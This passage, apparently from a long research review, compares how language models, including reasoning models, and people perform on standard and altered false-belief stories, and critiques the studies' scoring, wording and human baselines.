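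Asking the models to think step by step helped much less. GPT-4o's predictions of behaviour improved to 63% and Claude's to 77%, but Llama's did not improve. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrongly reasoned that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control, without explaining how the neighbour could know.

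*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that fits the snake answer, between deciding that someone's mental state matters and working out what that state is. Wagner and colleagues argue that most tests for language models examine only the second step, because the questions make it obvious that beliefs are at issue. To support this, they asked models how many layers of belief were involved in questions from Hi-ToM and FANToM. GPT-4o was nearly always right, so they conclude that its errors on such tests come from the second step. But identifying the layers when asked is easier than thinking of beliefs unprompted. SimpleToM's behaviour question comes closer to testing whether models do that, since it asks only what Mary will do. The reminder's large effect suggests that GPT-4o and the other two models often failed to think of beliefs unprompted.

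## Retests on models that reason before they answer

Several of the additions that corrected a model's answer in these experiments stated facts the model might have inferred, such as that Anna looks at the container or that Mary doesn't know about the mould. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering, might infer such facts without help. Older models improved little on altered stories when researchers merely asked them to think step by step.

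De Haan and colleagues at Leiden University retested Ullman's changes on four reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They also ran Claude with its thinking switched off, which was not possible with the other three. Their paper came out in January 2026, but the same scores had already appeared in de Haan's bachelor thesis, *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks*. The thesis is dated 27 August 2025, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.

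### New stories for the same changes

Ullman's stories had been public for more than two years, so the models might have seen them in training. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote a new story for each of his eight changes. They replaced the bag of popcorn with a shoe box labelled "nike shoes" that is full of children's toys and is found by Jake, a shoe enthusiast. They replaced the cat with a flower that Adu puts somewhere before school and Lin moves while he is away. For the unreadable label they wrote a different plot, in which Jake cannot read a road sign on his way to Leiden. They printed all eight stories but reported no score for the one that asks where the person who moved the flower will look for it. Ullman's version of that question was one of his clearest tests.

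Each story has two questions. A model scored 1 on a question if its answer and reasoning were both right, 0.5 if its reasoning was nearly right, and 0 if its reasoning was wrong. It also scored 0.5 if it switched to or from the right answer when the researchers asked why. The table lists the two scores in question order.

| Story | Claude, thinking | Claude, not thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
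|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Jake cannot read the road sign | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| A friend tells Jake about the toys | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Flower in transparent containers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
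| Flower "on" instead of "in" | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

The four reasoning models earned full marks for 34 of 40 answers on the first five stories, but for none of the 16 on the last two. The most important improvement was in handling the friend's warning and the phone call, because davinci-003's answers had almost completely ignored both. Every retested model, including Claude without thinking, correctly identified what Jake believes after the warning.

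The models do not seem to have answered by ignoring beliefs and stating the facts, although this shortcut works on most of the altered stories. It would also have given the right answers to the two flower stories that the models failed, and the wrong answer to the standard Sally-Anne story, on which all five scored perfectly. The models probably didn't simply learn the answers from discussions of Ullman's paper either, since they would then have learned the answers to his transparent-container and "on" stories too.

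Some of the lost marks probably come from the wording. GPT-5 scored 0 on a question about which way Jake turns at the sign, but he can't read the sign and nothing else in the story predicts his choice. R1 lost half a mark on a true-or-false question about the statement "he is delighted to find it". It reasoned that Jake expects toys and has no reason to be delighted about shoes, but then took his delight as a fact of the story and answered "true".

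### Claude with and without thinking

On the first five stories, Claude earned all 10 marks with thinking and 7 without. Six of its ten answers without thinking received half marks, so the gap depends on how much credit those answers get.

In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When De Haan and colleagues asked "Why?", it replied "You're right to question this!" and changed its answer to toys. They gave it half a mark because they think the model could solve the problem but did not reliably find the solution. But "Why?" can sound like an objection, and a model that readily gives way to objections might have changed its answer whatever it had said first. They did not ask Claude this question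 when thinking was on, because its reasoning summary served as its explanation.

When only full marks count as correct, thinking raised Claude's score on these stories from 4 to 10 out of 10. But the six improved answers came from only four stories. If thinking made no difference and each of the four stories were equally likely to improve or worsen, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

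### Does Adu see the flower?

The two stories that nearly every model failed have the same problem as Ullman's originals. In the transparent version, the room holds "an aquarium, and a transparent plastic bag with water". Adu puts the flower in the bag and leaves. Lin then "takes the flower out of the bag and puts it in the aquarium". The questions are where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The scoring implies that the right answer is the aquarium.

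In the other version, Adu puts the flower on a chest, and Lin "takes the flower off the chest and puts it on the suitcase". Here the expected answer is the suitcase. In both stories, Adu returns to the room, and the last sentence before the questions is "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away."

Neither story mentions Adu looking at anything. Ullman's "on" story at least had John look around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left that out. As with John and the cat, the reader has to assume that Adu notices what is in plain view, while the story stresses that his information is out of date. "Chest" is therefore a defensible answer, at least for the moment he comes through the door, and the zero scores are weak evidence of a failure to reason about beliefs.

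They still have some value, because the phone-call story ends with the same sentence, which nearly contradicts the rest of that plot, and all four reasoning models answered correctly. So the sentence alone does not determine the answer. The models answered against it when the story stated that Lin told Adu about the move and Adu believed him, but followed it when they had to infer that Adu would see the flower. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern in the SCALPEL experiments, where it improved once the story stated what Anna perceived. De Haan and colleagues did not test a version that adds "Adu sees the flower on the suitcase," which would show whether the same is true here.

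### "This is a classic false belief task"

Claude's reasoning summary for the "on" story shows where the model went wrong. The summary correctly records that Lin moved the flower from the chest to the suitcase, so the model had not lost track of the flower. It then identifies the key point as Adu not knowing what happened while he was away, calls the story "a classic false belief task", and concludes that he will look on the chest. It doesn't mention what Adu can see when he walks in.

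In the classic version, the containers hide the object, so there is no need to check what the protagonist sees when he returns. A model that recognises this type of story and applies the usual solution would skip that check, which decides the answer in the altered version. The recognition that helps it on the standard story would then mislead it. Ullman suspected roughly this of GPT-3.5, but in Claude's case the recognition is written out.

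The summary doesn't prove that recognition caused the error. The phrase comes after Claude has already decided that Adu doesn't know, so it may only describe a conclusion Claude reached another way. De Haan and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer.

They found similar remarks in other answers and asked whether recognition might also explain the models' successes. They think it doesn't, because recognition couldn't account for the gains on other tests, such as the Strange Stories, which involve lies, sarcasm and bluffing. That is a fair argument about the models' overall improvement, but it doesn't rule out recognition as the explanation for their success on false-belief stories.

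### A more reliable search, or a missing picture

De Haan and colleagues conclude that training on step-by-step reasoning helped models solve these problems more reliably but did not give them a new way of thinking about minds. They think the ordinary models could already solve most of the problems, but an odd prompt easily threw them off. They take this idea from Yang Yue and colleagues, who reported that such training mainly helps a model reach answers that the underlying model could already reach given enough attempts.

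De Haan and colleagues suggest testing this by giving both kinds of model several attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 20% of the time would solve a problem at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. But most false-belief stories have only two plausible answers, and random guessing between them would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time, so the test would also need to grade the explanations. Without this test, the evidence comes mainly from comparing Claude with and without thinking, and de Haan and colleagues point out that Claude without thinking is not the underlying model either.

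For the two flower stories, they propose instead that people can picture the room and so notice at once that the flower is in plain view, whereas a model has to work this out from words. In support, they also cite a Strange Story in which a father walks into a kitchen where a pack of flour has burst and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but decided that the father hadn't noticed the mess.

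Two of their own results count against the idea that the models lack mental pictures. Claude without thinking earned full marks on the sarcasm stories, and nothing suggests that it pictures scenes better than Claude with thinking. All four reasoning models were also right, or nearly right, about the see-through shoe box, although that story too depends on an object being visible. The story includes the words "you can see what is inside" and has no sentence about what Jake doesn't know. This difference in wording explains the results at least as well as a lack of mental pictures does.

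*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models have some difficulty with perception. It tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions of 46 types. The average question on established types of task had a success rate near 100%, but median accuracy was only about 20% on questions about what another person perceives. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the models must often have favored a particular wrong answer. The models had to answer with only a letter, so they had no chance to reason in writing.

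A more modest explanation is that models often don't work out what a character perceives. In Kim and colleagues' thought-tracing method, a model goes through a story event by event, records what the character perceived, and keeps several weighted guesses about what the character thinks. When they removed the perception step, the scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on transfer stories fell by 13 to 20 percentage points. None of these is a reasoning model, but Claude's summary of the flower story also leaves out what the character perceives.

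### Reasoning models that assume a mistake

De Haan and colleagues wrote stories in which the protagonist is usually right, but reported scores for only seven of these stories. They graded the answers by hand and did not test any people. Kim and colleagues ran a larger test of whether reasoning models recognise true beliefs, using 600 questions from a reworded version of ToMi, the older collection of transfer stories.

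| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 76% | 58% | 67% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 73% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
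| QwQ-32B preview | 27.5% | 90% | 58.8% |

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini let the user set how much they reason. With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true beliefs, so its average did not change. The extra reasoning made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken, but no better at telling which ones were. A model that recognised the stories as false-belief tests and answered accordingly would produce this pattern, though Kim and colleagues did not check whether o3-mini's reasoning showed such recognition.

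Not every model shows this trade-off. More reasoning effort raised o1's score on true beliefs from 37% to 49%, with almost no loss on false ones. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ erred in the opposite direction, mostly naming the object's real location.

De Haan and colleagues reprint these results as evidence that reasoning makes models more robust. They point especially to FANToM, a test built from long conversations that gives credit only when a model answers every question in a set correctly. On FANToM, o1-preview scored 44% and GPT-4o scored 11%. But their version of the table leaves out the rows for ordinary models that Kim and colleagues asked to think step by step. With that instruction, GPT-4o reached 41% on FANToM, ahead of two reasoning models, R1, which scored 38%, and o3-mini, which never got above 2%. Kim and colleagues conclude instead that reasoning models do not consistently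 beat ordinary ones on these tests.

### Longer reasoning

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, reached a similar conclusion with somewhat newer models, though not with altered stories. On Hi-ToM, the test of beliefs about beliefs, R1 scored 55% and DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 scored 69%. OpenAI's o3 did better than GPT-4o, but its score fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning effort to 69% at the highest. The researchers describe a "slow thinking collapse", in which long deliberation on hard questions leads models to wrong answers.

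The set-up may explain part of that collapse. Where they could, Gong and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 tokens (word fragments). That is roughly 8,000 characters, at about four per token, and R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. If the cap applied to R1's reasoning, it may have caused some of those errors by cutting answers short. Forcing the small model Qwen3-8B to stop and answer after 1,500 tokens raised its score from 48% to 71%, which fits either explanation.

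Kim and colleagues also found that reasoning models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones on the ToMi stories. R1 averaged 9.7 separate lines of thought when it was wrong and 6.2 when it was right. Harder questions would lead to both more thinking and more errors, so this doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the errors.

### Where the evidence stops

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published retest of Ullman's changes on any model released in 2026. The newest model with scores on them is GPT-5, from August 2025. Studies of other theory-of-mind tasks have a similar lag. *OmniToM* (May 2026) reports results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and the newest models in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues,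 August 2026) reports data on economic games collected between August and October 2025.

The best models of 2025 handled stories with a friend's warning, a phone call or a label that the protagonist wrote, with occasional lapses. They consistently failed only two stories, which never mention whether Adu sees the flower. Sohail and colleagues also write, in the present tense, that language models fail simple modifications of theory-of-mind tests, which is too broad a claim for these models.

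## People and models given the same altered stories

Neither Ullman nor de Haan and colleagues tested people, so they decided themselves which answers to their altered stories were right. In November 2023, a group led by the psychologists James Strachan and Cristina Becchio tested both people and models on stories with four of Ullman's changes. People passed two and failed the other two, as Strachan, Albergo and colleagues report in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024).

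### The standard stories

The altered stories were a late addition to a larger study that compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on false beliefs, irony, hints, accidental insults and the Strange Stories. On the standard false-belief stories, people and all three models scored at or near 100%. On new stories that the researchers wrote with the same structure, only 5 of 51 people made a mistake, usually by giving an answer too vague to score, such as "He'll look in the room."

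These stories had unusual true-belief controls, in which the second character moves a different object and the one that matters stays where the protagonist left it. The right answer in both the false-belief stories and the controls is therefore the place where the protagonist left the object. A model that always named that place would get a perfect score without considering what anyone saw. The same strategy gives the wrong answer when the protagonist finds out about the move, as in three of Ullman's four changes to the cat story.

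### A referee's concert tickets

The first version of the paper had no altered stories. They were added after an objection from an anonymous referee with expertise in theory of mind, which appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a file of the referees' reports and the authors' replies. The referee was not surprised that GPT-4 could pass tasks that had been in print for decades, and added that the study's new stories still followed the old outline, in which one person puts something away and leaves, another moves it, and the first comes back. The referee wanted stories that departed from this outline and suggested one.

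Anna and Beth have tickets for a concert. Anna puts the tickets in the side pocket of her purse and hands the purse to Beth before going to the bathroom. While Anna is away, Beth considers taking the tickets out to see where they will sit. After Anna returns, Beth moves the tickets to the front pocket. When asked where Anna will look for the tickets at the venue, GPT-4 chose the side pocket because that was where she had put them.

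The referee pointed out that Beth only thought about the tickets while Anna was away, and moved them after Anna returned. The story has the usual elements of an unexpected transfer task in a different order. The referee guessed that developmental psychologists who "have seen a million" such tasks and were skimming the text would make the same mistake. If the guess is right, familiarity with the usual plot can cause this error even in people who clearly have a theory of mind.

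But the referee reported only one answer from GPT-4 and none from people. The story also does not say whether Anna, who is back when Beth moves the tickets, sees her do it. Most readers would probably assume that Anna notices someone going through her purse, but she could be looking the other way.

Strachan and colleagues adapted Ullman's four changes to the cat story instead of using the concert story, and gave the altered versions to people as well as models. They included people because nobody had checked Ullman's assumption that such changes should not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. In their reply to the referee, they warned against confusing what people "ought to" find trivial with what people actually find trivial.

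### Four changes and 757 people

The study used three plots: Kosinski's cat, a carton of orange juice that Mia moves while Lucy is at school, and some chocolate biscuits that a grandmother moves between Grace's visits. Each plot had a standard version and four altered ones, making 15 stories. Each of the 757 human participants read one story, so about 50 people read each version. Each model answered every story 15 times, always in a new chat.

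| Change | What happens in Lucy's story | Expected answer | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | Mia moves the juice from a clear plastic box to a glass-fronted cabinet | cabinet | failed (152 people) | failed | failed |
| "On" instead of "in" | Mia moves the juice from on top of the cupboard to on top of the fridge; Lucy looks around the kitchen | fridge | failed (152) | failed | failed |
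| Testimony | Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge; Lucy believes her | fridge | passed (150) | failed | failed |
| Question about the mover | The question is where Mia will look | fridge | passed (151) | not listed as a failure | passed |

When Strachan and colleagues write that people failed "half of these perturbations", they mean two of the four kinds of change, not that half of the people failed. They plot the average scores in a chart but describe them in words only as passes and failures, without giving a cut-off, so averages as different as 5% and 45% could both count as failing.

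On the two changes that people failed, they tended to make the same mistake as the models, saying that the character would look for the object where the character had left it.

### Why people might answer this way

Strachan and colleagues point to when the character could learn the truth. Lucy receives Mia's text message before she gets home, but in the version with the glass-fronted cabinet, she can find out only after she walks into the kitchen. The question was "When Lucy comes back home, where will she look for the orange juice?", so a reader who pictures Lucy at the door can reasonably name the place where she left the juice, as with John and the glass chest.

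The wording encourages this reading. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* prints all 15 stories, and each keeps some form of the sentence Ullman left in, such as "She doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away." People still passed the testimony stories, which the sentence almost contradicts. So the sentence alone did not determine their answers, but it may have influenced them in the stories where readers had to imagine the character's view of the object. Grace's story gives another reason to choose the old place, because she "always gets a chocolate biscuit" from the same container and might reach for it out of habit.

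The referee's remark about skimming suggests a different explanation. A reader who misses the word "transparent", or takes "on" for "in", has in effect read the standard story and given the right answer to that one. A text message takes up two sentences, and a question about Mia names her, so both are harder to miss. Skimming would therefore produce the same pattern of passes and failures as the timing explanation predicts. It fits the "on" stories less well, because they include an extra sentence in which Lucy looks around the kitchen. Asking people afterwards what the containers were made of would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Strachan and colleagues do not report such a check.

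Practice with the test is a less likely cause. Each person answered only one story, so nobody could have learned from earlier ones that the characters are usually mistaken.

Strachan and colleagues scored people against Ullman's expected answers. But these questions are about what an ordinary person would do, and ordinary people's predictions are some of the best evidence about that. If careful readers mostly chose the old place, it is odd to call their answer a failure. A model that gives the same answer as most readers has at least not shown that it understands people worse than they do.

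### Where people and models differed

The testimony stories are the clearest case of people succeeding where all three models failed. People answered the phone-call story correctly despite its leftover sentence, so the wording does not excuse the failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This supports counting the story among Ullman's fairest tests.

These results also affect how to interpret the later failures of reasoning models. People handled the phone call but not the transparent containers or the "on" story, and de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models. The match is only rough, because the two groups of researchers used different stories and scoring. People and models may also have failed for different reasons. Claude's summary called the "on" story "a classic false belief task", but Strachan and colleagues do not report why people answered as they did.

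The referee raised much the same issue in the second round of review. The referee thought the models seemed "much worse than people" on the altered stories, and that the paper had not addressed whether people made the same kind of mistakes. The referee argued that a machine that has seen the answer to $241 \times 3728$ thousands of times should get it right, but that a wrong answer to a new multiplication would be a reason to doubt that it can multiply. The fact that people also make mistakes in multiplication would not remove that doubt.

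Strachan and colleagues agreed that the reasons for errors matter, but answered mainly by citing their experiments on accidental insults, which examine why models fail on a different test. In those experiments, GPT-4 could work out that a speaker had unknowingly offended someone but often would not commit to that answer. The study includes no comparable experiments for the glass cabinet or the text message.

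Strachan and colleagues also argued that the altered stories are hard to interpret because they require physical knowledge about transparency and the relations between objects. The referee replied that the standard story also depends on knowing that people can't see into a room they have left. That is true, but the demands differ, because standard stories state that the protagonist left, while the glass-cabinet story requires the reader to infer that she sees the juice.

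### Changing only when the character leaves

Comparisons between people and models are cleaner when only one knowledge cue changes and the story leaves as little as possible open to interpretation. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, published in *Cognitive Science* in 2023. In one of their stories, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna later moves it to a basket. In the true-belief version, Sean watches her move it before he goes to the kitchen. In the false-belief version, she moves it while he is in the kitchen.

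Sean leaves and comes back in both versions, so a model can't answer correctly from his absence alone. It has to use the order of events, as in the concert story, but here the text states that he watches.

The researchers wrote 12 such scenarios. They varied whether the character saw the move, which place the story mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and how the final sentence was worded. That gives $12 \times 2^4 = 192$ passages. Because every passage mentioned each place twice and the last-mentioned place varied, neither counting mentions nor repeating the most recent one would reliably give the right answer.

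They tested the January 2022 version of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). For each passage, they compared the probabilities it gave to the place where the object started and the place where it ended up:

$$\text{log-odds} = \log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end})$$

A positive value means the model favoured the starting place, which is right if Sean missed the move and wrong if he saw it. GPT-3 was right on 74.5% of the passages, while people were right 82.7% of the time.

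### How the exclusions affect the gap

The figure for people depends heavily on which participants are included. Trott and colleagues paid 1,156 people on the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to read one passage and complete its last sentence with a single word. They also asked each person where the object really was at the start and at the end. They excluded 513 people who got at least one of these locations wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers, and 17 who completed the sentence with a word for neither location, leaving 613 participants.

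| Answers counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, choosing between the two places | 74.5% |
| GPT-3, most probable next word of any kind | 73.4% |
| People who met all the requirements | 82.7% |
| Everyone who named one of the two places | 73.1% |
| Everyone | 55.8% |

People therefore score about eight points above GPT-3 or one point below it, depending on the exclusions. There are good reasons to prefer the higher figure. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the factual questions named neither place, which suggests many of these participants did not read the passage properly (some may have been bots). The researchers also registered their exclusion rules in advance, so they could not have chosen them to raise people's scores.

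But they did not apply the same filter to GPT-3's score. The model answered both factual questions correctly on about 165 of the 192 passages (86%). Its score of 74.5%, or 143 correct answers, covers all 192, including the passages whose facts it got wrong. Its accuracy on the 165 alone could be anywhere from 70% to 87%, depending on how many of the 143 correct answers were about the rest. GPT-3 could therefore score higher or lower than attentive people if it were tested only on the passages it had followed.

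People completed the sentence on a new page, so they apparently also had to remember the passage, while GPT-3 had the full text as its input.

In a second analysis, which did not depend on average scores, Trott and colleagues tested whether GPT-3's log-odds could predict which place people would name, and whether also knowing if Sean saw the move improved the prediction. It did, so people's answers depended on what the character knew in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not capture. The test included only people who passed the factual questions.

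### The same passages on 41 open models

One retired model is a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with downloadable parameters on the 192 passages. The models came from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. The study reused the answers of the 613 people.

After a correction for the number of tests, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that their log-odds shifted reliably in the right direction when the character saw the move. A model can be sensitive in this sense and still answer many questions wrongly. If its log-odds are $+3$ when Sean misses the move and $+1$ when he watches it, both values are positive, so it names the box both times and is right only half the time. The average accuracy of the 41 models was 56.4%,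 not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5% accuracy, the same as GPT-3. Larger models generally did better, with accuracy rising by about eight points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion-parameter one. Neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions had a clear effect once the researchers accounted for size.

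None of the models matched people's score of 82.7%, and none could fully account for the effect of the character's knowledge on people's answers. Trott and colleagues conclude that human reasoning about beliefs may depend on something beyond the statistics of language. The choice of models limits the evidence for this. The gap between the best model and people is about the size of the gain from one tenfold increase in parameters, and the researchers left out the leading commercial models, which they expect would score higher. Leaving them out was reasonable, because companies disclose too little about how they train these models to use them in a test of what language exposure alone can teach. But the result can't show how people compare with the best models of 2026.

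These results also give some evidence on the referee's question of whether people and models make the same mistakes. The log-odds of the best-matching model, a version of OLMo 2 13B, explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from item to item. That is a modest overlap for two groups whose average scores were only eight points apart. Some of the mismatch may be noise in the human data, because there were only about three people per passage (613 people across 192 passages).

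### "Thinks" and "goes to get"

Half of the passages ended with a sentence like "Sean thinks the book is in the", and half with one like "Sean goes to get the book from the". (The 2026 paper paraphrases the second kind as "looks for the book in the".) Sean knows the same things either way, so the wording should make no difference.

The wording made a difference, first for GPT-3, which leaned towards the starting place after "thinks" and towards the object's real location after "goes to get". In 2026, Trott and colleagues found the same tendency in people and in most of the open models. In their statistical model, the odds of a person naming the starting place were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after "goes to get" ($e^{1.02} \approx 2.8$). The median for the 41 models was 2.9, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect.

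The researchers suggest that "thinks" hints at a mistaken belief. Someone who says that John thinks the shop is open often means that it might not be, and a model could learn this association from text alone. The other sentence may also have contributed, because Sean can only succeed in getting the book from where it really is, which could make readers think of that place. The design has no neutral third wording to show how much each sentence matters.

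In all eight of Ullman's stories, davinci-003 gave the wrong word a higher probability after the direct prompt, which mentions a belief, than after the indirect one. Trott and colleagues' results support Kosinski's suspicion that mentioning a belief hints at a mistake, and they suggest that people share this bias. Some of davinci-003's extra errors on the direct prompts may reflect ordinary English usage more than a weakness specific to the model. But the bias can't explain why the model still favoured "chocolate" on the indirect prompt after the friend's warning. Nor can it explain why people failed the glass-container stories, because Strachan and colleagues asked only where the character would look.

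### How comparable the human scores are

People scored close to 100% on Strachan and colleagues' standard stories but 82.7% on Trott and colleagues' passages, even though the second figure excludes everyone who got the facts wrong. The studies differ in several ways that could affect people's scores.

| | Strachan and colleagues, altered stories | Trott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Prolific, at a rate of £12 an hour | Mechanical Turk, $1 each |
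| Stories per person | 1 | 1 |
| Questions checking the facts | none reported | 2 |
| Different plots | 3 | 12 |
| Answers from each model | 15 per story | 1 set of probabilities per passage |

How a model compares with humans can thus depend on where researchers recruited the human participants and how they screened them. BigToM's human baseline also calls for caution because it came from only 20 people.

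Both studies gave each person a single story and started the model fresh each time, so neither could learn from earlier items. But 15 runs of GPT-4 on one story are not equivalent to 50 people, who differ from one another. The runs show how consistently one model answers that wording, and if the model misreads it, they will all repeat the same mistake. For both people and models, the conclusions about transparent containers are based on only three plots.

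In both studies, the researchers decided on the right answers before they tested anyone. This causes little trouble in Trott and colleagues' passages, because a man who watches someone put his book in a basket knows that it is there. When attentive people miss such a question, they have probably made a slip. That decision matters much more for the glass cabinet, where the expected answer depends on what Lucy notices and when. If researchers kept only stories for which more than 90% of people gave the expected answer, much as Kim and colleagues did with BigToM, the transparent-container and "on" versions as a group would not qualify.

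## Failures of children and adults on changed belief tasks

Psychologists have been altering false-belief tasks since the 1980s, mostly to find out why three-year-olds fail them. Their results show that a child's score depends on much more than an understanding of belief. Older children who have begun to pass the standard tasks still fail some altered versions.

### How the details of a task change children's scores

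*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) collected 178 studies and used 143 of them, with 591 conditions in total. A condition is one group of children doing one version of a task. The main analysis covered 362 conditions in which the children judged someone else's belief and nearly all remembered the facts of the story.

At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They reached 50% correct at 44 months and were reliably above chance from their fourth birthday. Almost all the tasks offered two answers, so guessing would have produced 50% correct at every age. The youngest children instead consistently named the object's real location.

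Several changes made the tasks easier. Wellman and colleagues report how much each one multiplied the odds of a correct answer, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of being correct. A child who is right half the time has odds of 1, so a change that multiplies the odds by 1.90 raises that child's probability of being correct to $1.90/2.90$, or about 66%.

| Difference | Odds multiplied by | A score of 50% becomes |
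|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the object to trick the protagonist | 1.90 | 66% |
| The child makes the move or helps with it | 1.96 | 66% |
| The experimenter states or pictures the protagonist's belief | 1.92 | 66% |
| The object no longer exists when the question comes | 2.17 | 68% |
| The child is a year older | 2.94 | 75% |

Children's scores also varied by country. At the age when American children scored 50%, Australian children scored 69% and Japanese children 40%. But it made no detectable difference whether the protagonist was a puppet or a real person, whether the task involved a transfer or unexpected contents, or whether children were asked what the protagonist would think or where he would look.

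In some versions of the task, the experimenter told the child that Maxi thinks his chocolate is in the drawer, then asked where Maxi thinks it is. The youngest children still did no better than chance, although they only had to repeat what they had been told. Davinci-003 made the opposite mistake on BigToM by repeating a stated belief after the protagonist had corrected it.

None of the changes in the table helped younger children more than older ones. Even when a task combined a trick, a stated belief and an absent object, the statistical model predicted above-chance scores only for children aged 40 months or older. Wellman and colleagues conclude that children acquire a new understanding of belief during the preschool years, and that younger children do not fail only because the tasks are difficult.

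In *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, Westra (2016) describes a long dispute between empiricists, who think children acquire the concept of belief at around four, and nativists, who think younger children have the concept but lack the attention and other resources to use it. In *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, Scholl and Leslie (2001) call the meta-analysis methodologically useful but say it makes no progress on what mechanisms underlie theory of mind. Steady improvement with age could come from better attention and memory or from a new concept.

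The meta-analysis also covers only the changes researchers had tried by 1998. Hansen (2010), in *If you know something, say something*, changed the conversation surrounding the question, and three-year-olds then passed three false-belief tasks.

### Bloom and German's two reasons

Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task as a test of theory of mind*, argue that the task demands too much and too little. It demands too much because, to pass, a child must also follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the move, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. The child must also set aside the usual assumption that beliefs are true, which takes effort even for someone who knows that beliefs can be false.

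Bloom and German's best evidence comes from tasks with the same structure as false-belief tasks but no beliefs. In the false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. In the screens task, the child sees a marble go into a box, and a screen then hides the box. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts another marble into an identical box and then moves that marble to a basket. The child has to say where the hidden marble is. Three-year-olds fail both tasks, so their failure on false-belief tasks need not come from a problem with beliefs. Older autistic children pass both but fail false-belief tasks, so Bloom and German accept that these children have a specific difficulty with belief.

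The false-belief task also covers too little to test theory of mind as a whole, because people can reason about minds without reasoning about false beliefs. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put a toy on a high shelf and then asked a parent for help getting it. The children named the toy and pointed to the shelf more often if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there. They were adjusting to what the parent knew, about two years before most children pass a false-belief task.

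Bloom and German do not want to abolish the task. They say that failure may reveal little about a child's understanding but that success is informative, and that it would be "big news" if a chimpanzee or a two-year-old passed. This assumes that there is no easier way to pass than by understanding beliefs. Later research on true-belief stories has given reasons to doubt that assumption.

### Children who pass the false-belief task and fail its control

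In three studies of 188 children, reported in *True or False*, Boyer, Fabricius and colleagues (2010) found that three-year-olds passed true-belief tasks, four- and five-year-olds tended to fail them, and older children passed again. Most children did not reason about beliefs consistently until after the age of six. Researchers had previously given true-belief controls mainly to three-year-olds, who pass them easily by naming the object's real location, and had assumed that older children would find them even easier.

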